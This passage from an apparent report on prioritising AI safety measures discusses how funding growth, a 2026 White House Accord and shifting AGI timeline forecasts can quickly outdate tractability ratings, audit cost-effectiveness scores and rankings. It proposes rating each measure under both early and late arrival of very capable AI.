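| Gekker and colleagues | Before publication in 2026 | The White House Accord created demand for auditors |

The growth in funding matters for O'Brien and colleagues' tractability ratings because respondents judged what an extra $10 million would achieve. An area that has since received several large grants may have less use for another $10 million, or it may now have enough trained people to spend the money well.

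Political feasibility can change even faster. Romanosky and colleagues' panel thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely for five to ten years. Lawfare reports that after Mythos appeared in 2026, some US officials proposed strict licensing before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested that companies should have to prove their models are safe, as drug makers must for new drugs. The Accord that followed was voluntary, so the panel may still be right about legislation.

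The Accord could also lower the cost-effectiveness score of security audits, because Gekker and colleagues divide by existing efforts. If they had counted no existing efforts, one new programme would halve the score from 1.74 to 0.87, still high enough for the published top ten. Six new programmes, one for each signatory, would cut it to about 0.25, well below tenth place, even though the need for a good audit standard has become more urgent.

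Forecasts can become outdated within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

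Individual forecasters also change their minds in both directions. FutureSearch reports that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland lengthened their timelines to artificial general intelligence during 2025 and shortened them again in early 2026. The AI Futures Project then shortened its timelines slightly in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If such changes move the estimated chance of early arrival across 44 percent, A and B swap places, even though the measures themselves have not changed.

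A panel could rate each measure twice, once assuming very capable AI arrives early and once assuming it arrives late. Readers could then weight the ratings by their own probability of early arrival and recalculate the ranking whenever that probability changed. For O'Brien and colleagues' 105 research areas, this would mean up to 210 importance ratings instead of 105, a heavy burden when it was already hard to find three raters for some areas. Asking for both ratings only in the highest-ranked areas would take less work, but it would miss any area that ranks low now and would rise if very capable AI arrived sooner than expected.
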